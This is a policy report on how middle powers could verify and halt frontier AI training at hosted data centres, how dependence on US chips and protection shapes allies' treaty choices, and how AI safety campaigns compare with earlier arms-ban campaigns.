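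Next, the operator would register its chips by type and serial number, and the state could check the register against customs records and the site's electricity supply. Even outsiders can roughly estimate a site's computing power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers do this by counting cooling fans in satellite images. They think four out of five estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. They can also sometimes tell whether a building is in use. In May, a drone video of a data centre in New York State showed that its fans weren't turning, and at an Alibaba site in China, snow had settled on some of the cooling units. A government should be able to check much more accurately, because it could meter the site's electricity and enter the building.

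The state could also use the register to estimate the largest model a site could train in a given time. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it takes more than 10²⁵ operations. At 1 GW, Stargate UAE would have the equivalent of about 2 million H100s, which could perform that many operations in less than two hours if they ran at 40% of their maximum speed. The single building at Sines would take less than five days. A treaty that copied this threshold would therefore make almost every site report constantly. A threshold of 10²⁷ would distinguish better between sites, since Stargate UAE could reach it in a week and Sines would need about 15 months.

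Developers would have to report any training run above the threshold before starting it. The report should cover the whole run, because a company could otherwise split the work among several countries and stay below the threshold in each. Covering the whole run matters more if the Emirates replace one campus with many connected sites.

A host state cannot easily tell whether a developer is hiding a training run, because the same chips can train a model and serve customers. A large training run keeps thousands of chips working in step, so power demand stays high day and night, with sudden dips when the chips pause to synchronise or save progress. The power used to serve customers usually rises and falls with the working day. A grid operator could see the difference, but a company could disguise it by filling quiet hours with other jobs or smoothing the load with batteries.

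Some training also looks like ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a model produces huge numbers of answers and learns from the ones that score well. Most of the computing goes into producing those answers, which is the same work as answering customers. The state could therefore treat electricity data as a reason to investigate, but not as proof that a data centre is training a model.

Inspectors inside the building could check serial numbers, see how the chips are connected and read records of the jobs the chips ran, though a dishonest operator could falsify those records. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors could compare it with the training run the developer reported. This method would require changes to the chips' software and protection for trade secrets, so a coalition could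 not rely on it at first.

Finally, the state could order the operator to stop. It could enforce a complete shutdown by disconnecting the site from the grid and blocking fuel for its generators. A ban on training alone would be weaker, because the state would have to keep checking that the operator complied. Neither order would give the state control of the model, because the owner could copy it abroad before inspectors arrived. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in under three minutes. The files needed to resume an unfinished training run are several times larger, but the owner could still move them in time.

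### What the owners and Washington could do

The strongest limit on a host is its need for more American chips. The Abu Dhabi campus depends on an agreement between the US and UAE governments, described in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). When Washington approved chips for G42 that November, it attached security and reporting requirements. It could also allow only approved staff into the server halls, which would keep out the host's inspectors. If the host issued a stop order, Washington could hold back the next shipment. A data centre without new chips loses value quickly because each generation of chips is much more efficient than the last.

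Close allies have had easier access to chips, but that access depends on American regulations that can change quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that restricted chip exports to most of the world and largely exempted 18 partners, including Norway, Finland, Sweden, Canada, Japan and South Korea. The Trump administration dropped it four months later. A future rule could set conditions for those partners too.

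American law also applies to American companies abroad. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can obtain a court order for data that an American provider controls, even if the servers are in Finland. Finland could still inspect the servers, but the US government could obtain records that the company kept for Finnish inspectors. A US ban on sharing information with the host state would hinder inspections more. An order like the one that barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models could force a company to choose between breaking American law and refusing a foreign inspection.

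Investment claims pose a limited risk to host states. Some treaties let a foreign investor sue a government before an arbitration panel if it seizes an investment or treats the investor unfairly. American investors have this right against South Korea, but not against Norway, Sweden, Finland, Japan or the United Arab Emirates, and most lost it against Canada by 2023. Companies without this right can sometimes bring a claim through a subsidiary in a third country.

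Arbitration panels usually allow genuine safety rules that apply to everyone. In 2016, Uruguay won a case that Philip Morris had brought over the country's tobacco laws. Closing a site that the state has already approved is legally riskier. In 2021, Germany agreed to pay about €2.4 billion to four power companies, including Sweden's Vattenfall, to settle disputes over its accelerated closure of nuclear plants. Host states could reduce this risk by stating in the first licence that they may issue a stop order.

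Trade agreements mostly affect how a host state inspects data centres. The 2018 agreement among the United States, Canada and Mexico bars governments from demanding source code as a condition of letting a company sell or use software, but it allows a regulator to demand the code for a specific investigation or inspection. Examining a suspicious training run would therefore carry less legal risk for Canada than requiring every developer to hand over its code. Rules that in practice applied only to American companies could also lead to complaints of discrimination, although most trade agreements have exceptions for security.

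### Closing one gigawatt to frontier training

Suppose a host state bans frontier training at a 1 GW site in early 2028 but still lets the site serve customers. The developer has 12 GW in total, including this site, and its capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, roughly the rate OpenAI's forecast implies.

The developer would lose almost nothing, because it would move customers' requests to the restricted site and use the chips this freed elsewhere for training. As long as it had at least 1 GW of customer work to move, its total capacity for training and for serving customers would stay the same. The change might take days or weeks. The restriction would be more disruptive if the restricted site were the only one large enough to train the developer's next model, which is possible because sites of this size are rare.

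A complete shutdown would remove 1 GW of the developer's 12 GW, or about 8%. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the remaining 11 GW would grow back to 12 GW in about five weeks. A developer with 5.5 GW would lose 18% and, if its capacity was tripling each year, would need about two months to recover. In both cases the developer would stay behind its original plan until it found or built a replacement. Building one could take two and a half years, which is how long Epoch AI expects the Abu Dhabi site to take from the first land clearing to the full gigawatt.

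The host could lose much more than the developer. Epoch AI estimates that such a site costs about $38 billion to build, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for buildings, land and power equipment. The owner could ship many of the servers elsewhere, but the buildings would stay behind, perhaps empty. The site would use about $360 million of electricity a year at typical rates of use and Narvik's prices of 4 to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The host could sell that power to another buyer, but the next investor might demand better terms or go to another country.

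A host that issues a stop order could also lose access to frontier models, because the order could end the bargain of sites for access that Forethought recommends. That bargain would also give the companies a stronger position against their own government. In Abu Dhabi, the host and the companies have further interests in common. OpenAI has signed agreements there on energy, investment and public services, and regional funds are reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. If those funds invest, a stop order would reduce the value of the Emirates' own holdings.

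A ban on training alone therefore does little harm to either side because it changes so little, while a full closure does the host great harm and delays the developer by only weeks. Hosts would get more from reporting and inspection, which could reveal what companies are training without driving them away.

### Will power shortages strengthen the hosts?

Host states will have more to regulate as companies run short of power at home. Long waits for grid connections in Europe's older data centre hubs are pushing projects towards the Nordic countries and southern Europe, according to MUFG's *AI Weekly* (2026). *Europe 2031* forecasts that Europe's AI capacity will grow from about 2 GW at the end of 2026 to almost 21 GW in 2031.

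A closure would also set a developer back for longer if growth slowed. Europe 2031 projects that growth in the world's AI compute will fall from about 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031. At the slower rate, a developer that lost 8% of its capacity would need almost five months to recover, compared with five weeks in the example above.

But more data centres won't necessarily give the hosts a larger share of world compute. Europe 2031 projects that other regions will grow too, and that Europe's share will rise briefly, then end the period slightly above today's 5%. It also assumes that the supply of chips limits total compute more than the supply of sites does. If that is right, a host that turns away a data centre mostly sends its chips to another country. Hosts would have much more bargaining power if chips were sitting unused for lack of electricity, because a company then couldn't replace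 a closed site at any price.

Even energy-rich countries face limits. The full campus in the Emirates could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

### Competition between hosts

Countries already compete for data centres. EnergyTech's *Finding True North* describes how Finland attracts companies such as Microsoft and Google with low electricity prices and help connecting to the grid, and Brookings criticises EU members for competing over where compute will go. A government that wants strict inspections has reason to fear losing projects to a neighbour with lighter ones. Saudi Arabia went further in a draft law of April 2025, which would let some foreign data centres operate there under another country's law. A host that agreed to this would give up much of its authority to regulate those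 data centres.

Companies may care more about fast decisions than light rules. A year's delay would cost a 1 GW site about $5 billion, based on scaling up an estimate by Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy. Inspectors and reports would cost a tiny fraction of that. A country could therefore impose strict rules and still win investment if it connected licensed sites to the grid sooner than its competitors.

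A treaty could set minimum conditions and forbid exemptions for favoured investors, so that its parties could not compete by offering lax rules. The parties could also recognise each other's safety checks, so that a developer approved in Canada would not have to repeat the process in Finland. They would still need national rules on land, water and electricity, which already differ enough that Slaughter and May's *Power and Place* (2026) covers seven European countries in separate chapters.

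The parties would also have to honour each other's stop orders. If Norway stopped a training run and Sweden let the same company resume it, Norway would lose the investment and gain nothing. A shared rule would prevent that, but the company could still move the run to the United States or another non-party. The Emirates, with the largest planned site, are therefore the most valuable host to recruit, but their American chip agreement and ties to OpenAI give them more reason than Norway or Finland to stay out.

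## How far does dependence on the United States limit its allies?

Dependence on the United States limits what its allies will put in a treaty more than it limits their willingness to sign one. Twelve of the 20 countries on the first list of the September Call are American treaty allies, and most allies have joined at least one treaty that Washington opposed. But they have balked when joining meant giving up American protection. An AI agreement that obliged them to withhold memory chips or chipmaking machines from American companies could endanger that protection, their trade and their access to American AI.

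### Protection, trade and technology

Allies depend most heavily on the American military. The United States has long kept about 50,000 troops in Japan and 28,000 in South Korea, and both countries, like NATO members, rely on American nuclear weapons. A threat to withdraw this protection would frighten allies, but it would be clumsy because the bases also serve American interests and China or Russia would gain from their closure. Washington can make smaller threats more easily. In 2017 the US defence secretary, Jim Mattis, reportedly warned his Swedish counterpart that signing the treaty banning nuclear weapons could harm military cooperation between the two countries, and Sweden did not sign.

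Tariffs let the United States put pressure on its allies quickly and with relatively little harm to itself. On 27 June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over Canada's new tax on large technology companies. Canada, which sent about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, dropped the tax two days later. That August, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against any country whose digital taxes or rules he thought discriminated against American companies. Countries that joined an AI treaty mostly affecting American AI companies could face the same threat.

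The third kind of dependence is on American chips, cloud services and AI models. A country that loses access to new chips can keep using the ones it has, but a model that runs on an American company's servers can become unavailable overnight. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its latest models, for "any foreign national, whether inside the US or outside", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone until 1 July.

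Anthropic said the department feared that the models could be compromised and fall into the wrong hands. The order applied to allies too, but for that reason rather than as a punishment. A government that had built either model into its hospitals or cyber defences would have lost it for almost three weeks, even if it had done nothing to offend Washington.

### When allies have defied Washington

The nuclear weapons ban is the clearest case of allies following the United States. On 17 October 2016, the United States sent its NATO allies a paper urging them to vote against opening negotiations, and to stay away if the talks went ahead. The United States warned that a ban could stop allies from taking part in nuclear planning and American nuclear forces from crossing their territory. In the UN committee vote ten days later, every NATO ally voted no except the Netherlands, which abstained. Japan,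 South Korea and Australia also voted no. Japan's disarmament ambassador attended the opening of the talks in March 2017, but announced there that Japan would not take part.

The Netherlands was the one ally that attended despite the American request to stay away, but it still agreed with Washington about the text and voted against the treaty.

The American paper probably had less influence than these votes suggest, because most of the governments that received it wanted to keep the nuclear umbrella anyway. An alliance with the United States was not enough to keep a country out of the nuclear ban treaty, since Thailand and the Philippines are both American treaty allies and both joined. They belong to South-East Asia's nuclear-weapon-free zone and do not plan their defence around American warheads.

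Allies behaved very differently over landmines. Britain, Germany, Canada, Japan and Australia all joined the Mine Ban Treaty after the United States refused, and found ways to limit the inconvenience to American forces. Germany and Japan, for example, held that American mines stored at US bases on their soil were outside their jurisdiction.

Most of the same countries joined the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Norway had started that process outside the CCW, again without the United States. American officials warned that the treaty could disrupt joint operations, since a soldier from a member country might commit a crime by helping an American unit that used the weapons. The negotiators responded with Article 21, which lets members join operations with countries outside the treaty that may use cluster munitions. Nearly every NATO member, along with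 Japan, South Korea and Australia, also joined the International Criminal Court, and Congress exempted them from its 2002 aid cuts.

In all three cases, an ally could join the treaty and still fight beside American forces. But to join the nuclear ban, a country that relied on American nuclear weapons for protection would have had to give up that protection. The ban also has no equivalent of Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which allows members to take part in military operations with countries outside the treaty.

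An AI agreement could resemble either kind of treaty. If members promised to test models and share incident reports, they could keep buying American chips and selling machines to American suppliers. Inspections of American-owned data centres would cause more friction, though negotiators could limit it by including protections for trade secrets. No similar clause could ease the friction from a promise to withhold memory chips from Nvidia, because the promise would be meant to hurt American AI development.

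### Pax Silica

The United States has been organising its allies' AI supply chains since 12 December 2025, when seven governments signed the declaration that founded Pax Silica. *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, lists them as Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. By August 2026 the group had 25 signatories, including India, Germany, the Netherlands, the EU and the United Arab Emirates, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The declaration is not legally binding. Members get access to joint investments in minerals, chips and data centres, and Washington encourages them to coordinate their export controls.

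At the group's second summit, on 25 and 26 June, 35 governments signed a separate text called the AI Opportunity Statement. According to the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they support "pro-innovation regulation" and aim to "champion a pro-growth regulatory environment". Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". But the signatories did not promise to avoid safety rules, so a government could require tests before a model's release without breaking anything it had signed.

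The American government then considered demanding more. On 14 August, Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) described a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the draft: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The draft describes Pax Silica membership as incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

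No public evidence shows that Washington sent the letter. The leaked copy had no date, Reuters could not establish whether or when it would be sent, and the State Department would not comment. The letter is best read as a sign of what some American officials wanted in August, not as a binding rule.

Even so, the wording matters for a coalition agreement. As Brookings points out, the draft never names China, and "duplicative initiatives" is broad enough to cover a project unrelated to China. A treaty on testing frontier models would hardly duplicate a supply-chain group, but one with its own export controls on chipmaking equipment would, and the expectations it set would certainly conflict with Washington's.

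The draft was mainly a reaction to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China's president, Xi Jinping, launched in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan joined it a month after joining Pax Silica and is the only country known to belong to both. This alarmed Washington because Kazakhstan has large reserves of minerals needed for advanced chips. China objected that forcing countries to choose sides would serve nobody's interests, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026).

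China's organisation gives developing countries an alternative to American technology, and Chinese models are cheap and often free to download. It offers much less to Japan or Norway, because China cannot replace the military protection they get from the United States, and Japan wants that protection partly against China. Access to Chinese models might not be more reliable than access to American ones either. ChinaTechNews reports that Beijing has been considering restricting foreign access.

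Ten Pax Silica members signed an AI agreement on 15 November at a retreat in San Francisco: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Maxwell's *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (2026) reported that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden would probably sign within days. On 25 November, the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily still counted only ten signatories in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), which called the group an "exclusive small circle".

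The ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration agreed to protect sensitive technologies and the ports, power grids and networks that AI supply chains depend on. They also plan five working groups and joint efforts against economic coercion and supply disruptions (Times of Oman, *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration*, 2026). The targets are Chinese practices, but if South Korea later joined a treaty that cut off memory chip supplies to the United States, Washington could say that Seoul was doing what it had promised to oppose.

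It is less clear what members will receive in return. In March the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found no record of how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent.

### What each ally has joined

The last two columns show membership of Pax Silica, as far as it is public, and the first list of signatories to the September Call.

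| | Mine Ban Treaty | Cluster munitions ban | Criminal court | Nuclear ban | Pax Silica | September Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| South Korea | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Guest at first summit | Yes |
| Germany, Netherlands, Norway | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Finland | Left in 2026 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
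| France | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Through the EU | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Australia | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

**Japan** depends on the United States in all three ways. American forces help protect it from China and North Korea, its flagship AI project will run on Nvidia processors, and in 2025 it promised $550 billion of investment in the United States in return for lower tariffs. It was a founding member of Pax Silica and signed both the June statement and the San Francisco Declaration.

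Japan is more cautious about texts that Washington has not endorsed. It did not sign the September Call, and it is unclear whether it signed the Paris declaration. Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* that the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, urged closer cooperation on AI safety at the meeting but did not sign the final document. The Dutch government, however, lists Japan as a signatory.

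Japan does not reject binding rules on principle. In February 2025 it signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which is legally binding but sets no limits on frontier development. President Biden's government had signed it five months earlier, so Japan took no diplomatic risk.

South Korea's memory chips give it the most leverage of any likely member, but it also has the strongest reason not to use that leverage, because North Korea has nuclear weapons and Seoul is within range of its artillery. South Korea stayed out of all three weapons bans, although joining the landmine ban would have meant giving up less American help than joining the nuclear ban. The threat from North Korea explains this better than pressure from Washington, which wanted an exception for Korea in the landmine negotiations at Oslo. In 2025 South Korea also agreed to invest $350 billion in the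 United States as part of a tariff deal.

South Korea signed the first Pax Silica declaration and the San Francisco Declaration but neither the Call nor the Paris declaration. It does cooperate on safety at a technical level, and in July 2026 its AI Safety Institute signed a memorandum with Canada's (Khan, 2026, *Canada, South Korea sign AI safety and innovation agreement*). It also has its own AI law, in force since January 2026. The government seems willing to regulate AI at home and share research abroad, but not to join a bloc that Washington might resent.

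Canada is the most exposed to American trade pressure and has kept the greatest distance from American AI diplomacy. It attended the first Pax Silica summit as a guest, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. In June, The National named 21 of the 24 members, and Canada was not among them. Canada also did not sign in San Francisco. It did sign the Call and the Paris declaration. In February it agreed with Germany to launch a Sovereign Technology Alliance, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026).

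Canada used to be less keen on acting without Washington. After becoming AI minister in 2025, Evan Solomon said Canada would not act alone on AI governance if the United States and China weren't interested, paNOW reported. Trump's tariffs and his talk of making Canada the 51st state have since made independence from Washington popular with Canadian voters. This shift in public opinion may have done more to change the policy than any new concern about frontier models.

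The technology has not become independent as quickly. According to Policy Options, Canada has a $240 million deal with Cohere, a Toronto AI company that is working with the American cloud firm CoreWeave on a data centre in Ontario. A Microsoft executive admitted at a French Senate hearing that American firms cannot protect customers' data from the US government, according to an earlier Policy Options article (2026).

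**The European allies** rely on the United States to deter Russia, and they buy most of their cloud services from American companies. Their governments have also signed the most contradictory set of texts. Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway belong to Pax Silica and signed the Call. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) justified the EU's signature partly as a contribution to Europe's "tech sovereignty", shortly after the Commission proposed measures to build up European chipmaking. France initially opposed joining, according to Brookings.

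Some allies are also looking for additional military protection. France and Finland held the first meeting of a joint Nuclear Steering Group in Paris on 27 October, the Élysée announced. France has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, and they would not replace American troops, but a second nuclear ally would leave Finland with a little less to fear from a quarrel with Washington.

### Does dependence decide the matter?

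Dependence on the United States did not determine which governments signed the Call, a text that Washington disliked. Estonia and Latvia border Russia and could not defend themselves without NATO, yet both signed. So did Canada, which relies on trade with the United States, and the United Arab Emirates, which needs American approval for its chips. France, which has its own nuclear weapons and so relies less on American protection, did not sign.

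The draft letter did not deter many governments either. Five weeks after it leaked, eight Pax Silica members and the president of the European Commission signed the Call. Kazakhstan also signed, and so joined an American group, a Chinese organisation and a Nordic initiative within four months. Two of the eight, Germany and the Netherlands, were still expecting to join the San Francisco Declaration in November, so Washington had apparently not excluded them for signing the Call.

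An obvious weakness of this evidence is that countries gave up almost nothing by signing the Call. It gave Washington no reason to retaliate beyond Trump's speech against "globalist" schemes. Japan, South Korea and Britain may have stayed away to please the United States, but each had other possible reasons. Japan prefers voluntary codes, and Britain has its own plan for the G20. Australia and Singapore signed even though their ties to Pax Silica are just as close.

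Allies' responses to harder demands are more informative, but mixed. Canada dropped its technology tax in two days. The Dutch government has so far refused to accept American control over ASML's exports, and the criminal court's members have not changed its law despite the sanctions. Canada was defending a modest source of revenue, while the Dutch are defending one of the most valuable companies in Europe. An AI agreement would need members who valued it at least as highly as the Dutch value ASML, and most governments have shown no sign yet that they do.

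The agreement's contents could also reduce US pressure on its members. A State Department official said in June that the United States opposed working with international bodies on AI frameworks but saw "potential benefits" in coordinating with partners on some issues, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Members could probably share incident reports and test results and face at most a complaint, but they would be likely to face tariffs or delayed chip licences if they restricted supplies.

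### Towards Washington or towards each other?

Allies first reacted to unreliable access by moving closer to the United States. At the June summit, 35 governments signed the Opportunity Statement while foreign nationals were still barred from Anthropic's two models. The EU joined Pax Silica the same week. A State Department representative told The National that American dominance and the protection of critical technologies were "not mutually exclusive".

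The allies had little choice in the short run, because no other friendly country could supply models or processors of the same quality. A government worried about losing access has reason to stay on good terms with the supplier. Some governments may also have hoped that membership would earn them an exemption next time, although neither the June statement nor the reported terms of the San Francisco Declaration guarantees one.

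Allies have also been making arrangements with each other. Canada's agreements with Germany and Norway came before the cut-off, which then gave allies a better reason to continue. E&E News' *Canada bids to lead middle powers in AI sovereignty race* describes the strategy Canada released in June, which aims to reduce reliance on American technology giants and treats AI as critical infrastructure.

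A country can pursue both responses, as Norway has by joining Pax Silica and exploring frontier models with Canada. Signing American declarations may maintain a country's supply of chips, but Washington could still stop that supply. Joint investment with other allies could eventually make a cut-off less damaging, but partners that still depend on Nvidia processors and American cloud services have little protection for now.

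To shorten that wait, Brookings suggests that middle powers stockpile advanced chips, write software that can move between cloud providers, and keep downloadable models ready in case access to the best ones stops. These measures would help a government hold out longer, though they wouldn't close the gap with the American laboratories. A country that would lose its hospitals and power grid within days would probably have to give in, as Canada did over its tax. If it could keep those services running for a year on stored chips and older models, it would have time to negotiate.

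## Can AI safety campaigns do what the landmine and nuclear campaigns did?

AI safety campaigns already do much of what the landmine and nuclear campaigns did, from briefing lawmakers to drafting bills, but no group of governments has joined them in planning a treaty. The campaigns also disagree about what to ask for, and the disasters they fear most have not happened. The landmine campaign made a single demand and could point to thousands of amputees, and from October 1996 it had the support of a foreign minister who had set a deadline for a treaty.

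### What the earlier campaigns did

| Campaign | Founded | Size | One documented effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Campaign to Ban Landmines | 1992, by six organisations | More than 1,000 organisations by 1997 | Belgium passed the first national ban in 1995, after lobbying by a founding member, Handicap International |
| Coalition for the International Criminal Court | 1995 | About 2,500 organisations | The court's statute lists sexual slavery and forced pregnancy as crimes, as campaigners for women's rights had asked |
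| ICAN | 2007 | 468 organisations in 2017 | Its Dutch partner PAX won a parliamentary debate with a petition of about 45,000 signatures, and the Netherlands later attended the nuclear ban talks |
| Stop Killer Robots | 2012 | More than 250 organisations | CCW members agreed to discuss autonomous weapons seven months after its public launch |

The landmine and nuclear campaigns began by changing who counted as an expert. While mines were treated as a military subject, officers were the authorities. Campaigners made them a medical subject, on which surgeons and aid workers knew more. In 1991 Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights reported that at least one in every 236 Cambodians had lost a limb. The International Committee of the Red Cross then challenged the officers on military grounds with a 1996 study of 26 conflicts, which found none in which anti-personnel mines had played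 a major part in the outcome.

Survivors made the numbers harder to ignore. Tun Channareth, a Cambodian who had lost both legs to a mine, accepted the landmine campaign's Nobel Peace Prize in 1997. Setsuko Thurlow, who was 13 when the bomb fell on Hiroshima, addressed the nuclear ban negotiators in 2017.

Campaigners also wrote legal text. In 1997 a group of lawyers and scientists drafted a model treaty that covered every stage of nuclear disarmament. In 2014 the disarmament groups Article 36 and Reaching Critical Will proposed a much shorter treaty that would ban nuclear weapons and could go ahead without the nuclear-armed states. The 2017 treaty looks far more like the 2014 proposal than the 1997 model.

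Some campaigners worked inside the negotiations. Canada put a member of Mines Action Canada on its own delegation, and the landmine campaign had an observer's seat in Oslo. At the Rome conference on the criminal court, the group No Peace Without Justice lent lawyers to small delegations such as Sierra Leone's. The court coalition counted which governments supported each option and published the totals, so that a vocal minority could not claim that half the governments agreed with it. After the landmine treaty took effect, campaigners monitored compliance in an annual survey.

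Stop Killer Robots has also published research, tracked national positions and briefed delegates, without getting a treaty. Campaigners can make it easier for a government to call a treaty conference, but they cannot call one themselves.

### What the AI campaigns ask for

| Campaign | What should stop | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Scientists broadly agree it will be safe, and the public strongly supports it |
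| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Dangerous uses and behaviours, which governments still have to define | No end date |
| ControlAI | Development of superintelligence | No end date |
| PauseAI | Development of frontier AI | Developers can prove it is safe, and it is under democratic control |
| Joint call of September 2026 | Development, financing, deployment and sale of frontier AI | Governments and companies meet five conditions |

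The Future of Life Institute, an American group founded in 2014, has more than 35 full-time staff and the best-known signatories. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names Steve Bannon, the right-wing commentator, alongside the prince and Hinton, an AI pioneer. The number of signatures is unclear. The page for the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* shows 71,390, including 5,000 from another group's petition, while the institute's list of open letters appears to show 134,015.

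The institute has since become more specific. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), its president asked every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from the market. Middle powers could adopt all of these measures without the United States or China.

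The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to reach an international agreement with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. It gives examples of red lines, such as keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions, but deliberately endorses none. This made it easy to sign but left governments with no specific proposal to accept or reject. The deadline is less than four weeks away, and no such agreement is close.

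ControlAI, a British non-profit, lobbies legislators one at a time. By May 2026, about three staff members had persuaded 125 British parliamentarians, 32 of them from the devolved legislatures, to sign a statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* Roughly half of the politicians they met who were not already supporters agreed to sign. The analysis calls this one of the fastest campaigns of its kind in recent British politics, but it comes from members of a community that works with ControlAI.

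ControlAI has mobilised far fewer people in Britain than the climate campaign to which it has been compared. Friends of the Earth began campaigning for a climate law in 2005, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. Britain passed the law three and a half years after the campaign began. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent some 10,000 emails, which won perhaps five to ten signatures.

ControlAI also drafted a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. It would require the government to seek a global ban, but Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law.

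Among AI safety campaigns, PauseAI is the street protest movement. In an appeal for support, it wrote that it had raised only $600,000 since 2023 and had groups in more than 15 countries. PauseAI (2026) described its London march of 28 February, which drew just over 300 people, as the largest protest yet specifically about AI. By comparison, around a million people marched in New York for nuclear disarmament in June 1982.

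The broadest demand came on 29 September 2026 from more than 60 civil society organisations and experts working on digital rights, labour, race, gender and the environment (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). Their statement, reprinted in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), calls on governments to impose a moratorium immediately and start negotiating a binding agreement, and on investors to stop financing frontier AI in the meantime. The moratorium would end only when there was independent certification of models, disclosure of incidents and failed tests, legal liability for harm, a ban on capabilities that nobody can reliably control, and strict limits in sectors such as health and finance.

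### Who has a government partner?

None of these campaigns has a publicly known partnership with a core group of governments on frontier AI, and the September Call shows that they are far from one. The Future of Life Institute's policy director responded to it in *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel 2026) a week after Norway and Finland launched it. In the landmine process, campaigners helped governments plan the next meeting instead of reacting to its results from outside.

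The institute has come closer on autonomous weapons. In September it co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the UN human rights office and the Red Cross, where ministers called for negotiations to begin. It therefore knows how to work with diplomats, though most of them represent governments that did not sign the Call.

Canada looks like the best prospect. ControlAI says it has briefed more than 120 Canadian MPs and senators on the need for an international coalition against superintelligence. Its *Campaign Statement* asks Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" ban on developing superintelligence. The 13 listed supporters include Liberals, Conservatives and a member who signed on behalf of all Bloc Québécois MPs. Two of the Liberals, Steven Guilbeault and Jonathan Wilkinson, have served in cabinet. But backbenchers and former ministers cannot invite other countries to a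 conference the way Axworthy did.

### The missing single demand

The landmine campaign went to Oslo with the slogan "no exceptions, no reservations, no loopholes", and any delegate could tell whether a proposal met it. A government that wants to please AI campaigners has to choose between demands with very different consequences. A ban on superintelligence would leave today's products on sale, while the September moratorium would take frontier models away from the hospitals and companies already using them, which few governments would accept.

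The groups can work together when the text is general enough. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) brought the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI together with American trade unions and Christian organisations. A narrower demand may also be emerging, since Aguirre's statement and the moratorium call both propose a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. That is a better candidate for a treaty than "frontier AI" because it describes something developers do rather than whichever models are newest. The drafters would still have to define where ordinary automated programming ends and self-improvement begins.

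### Victims now and victims later

AI already has victims. In September 2025, parents whose teenage sons had killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots testified before the US Senate. The moratorium call also lists mass fraud, surveillance and lost entry-level jobs. These harms give campaigners witnesses, but they mostly support laws on products and employment, which a government can pass without joining a treaty on how laboratories train AI models.

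Losing control of a very powerful AI system is the harm that would most justify a treaty, but it has not happened, so there are no survivors to testify about it. ICAN had a similar difficulty, because a nuclear war between major powers is also hypothetical, but it could show delegates what a single bomb had done to a city. AI campaigners have only forecasts, laboratory experiments and a few incidents in which nobody died.

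### An industry that agrees with its critics

Landmine makers were easier opponents for campaigners than AI companies would be. In 1997 Human Rights Watch said 17 of the 47 American companies it had linked to mine production had agreed to stop supplying parts. Mine parts were a trivial business for a company like Motorola, but frontier AI is the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic, and their suppliers and investors depend on it too.

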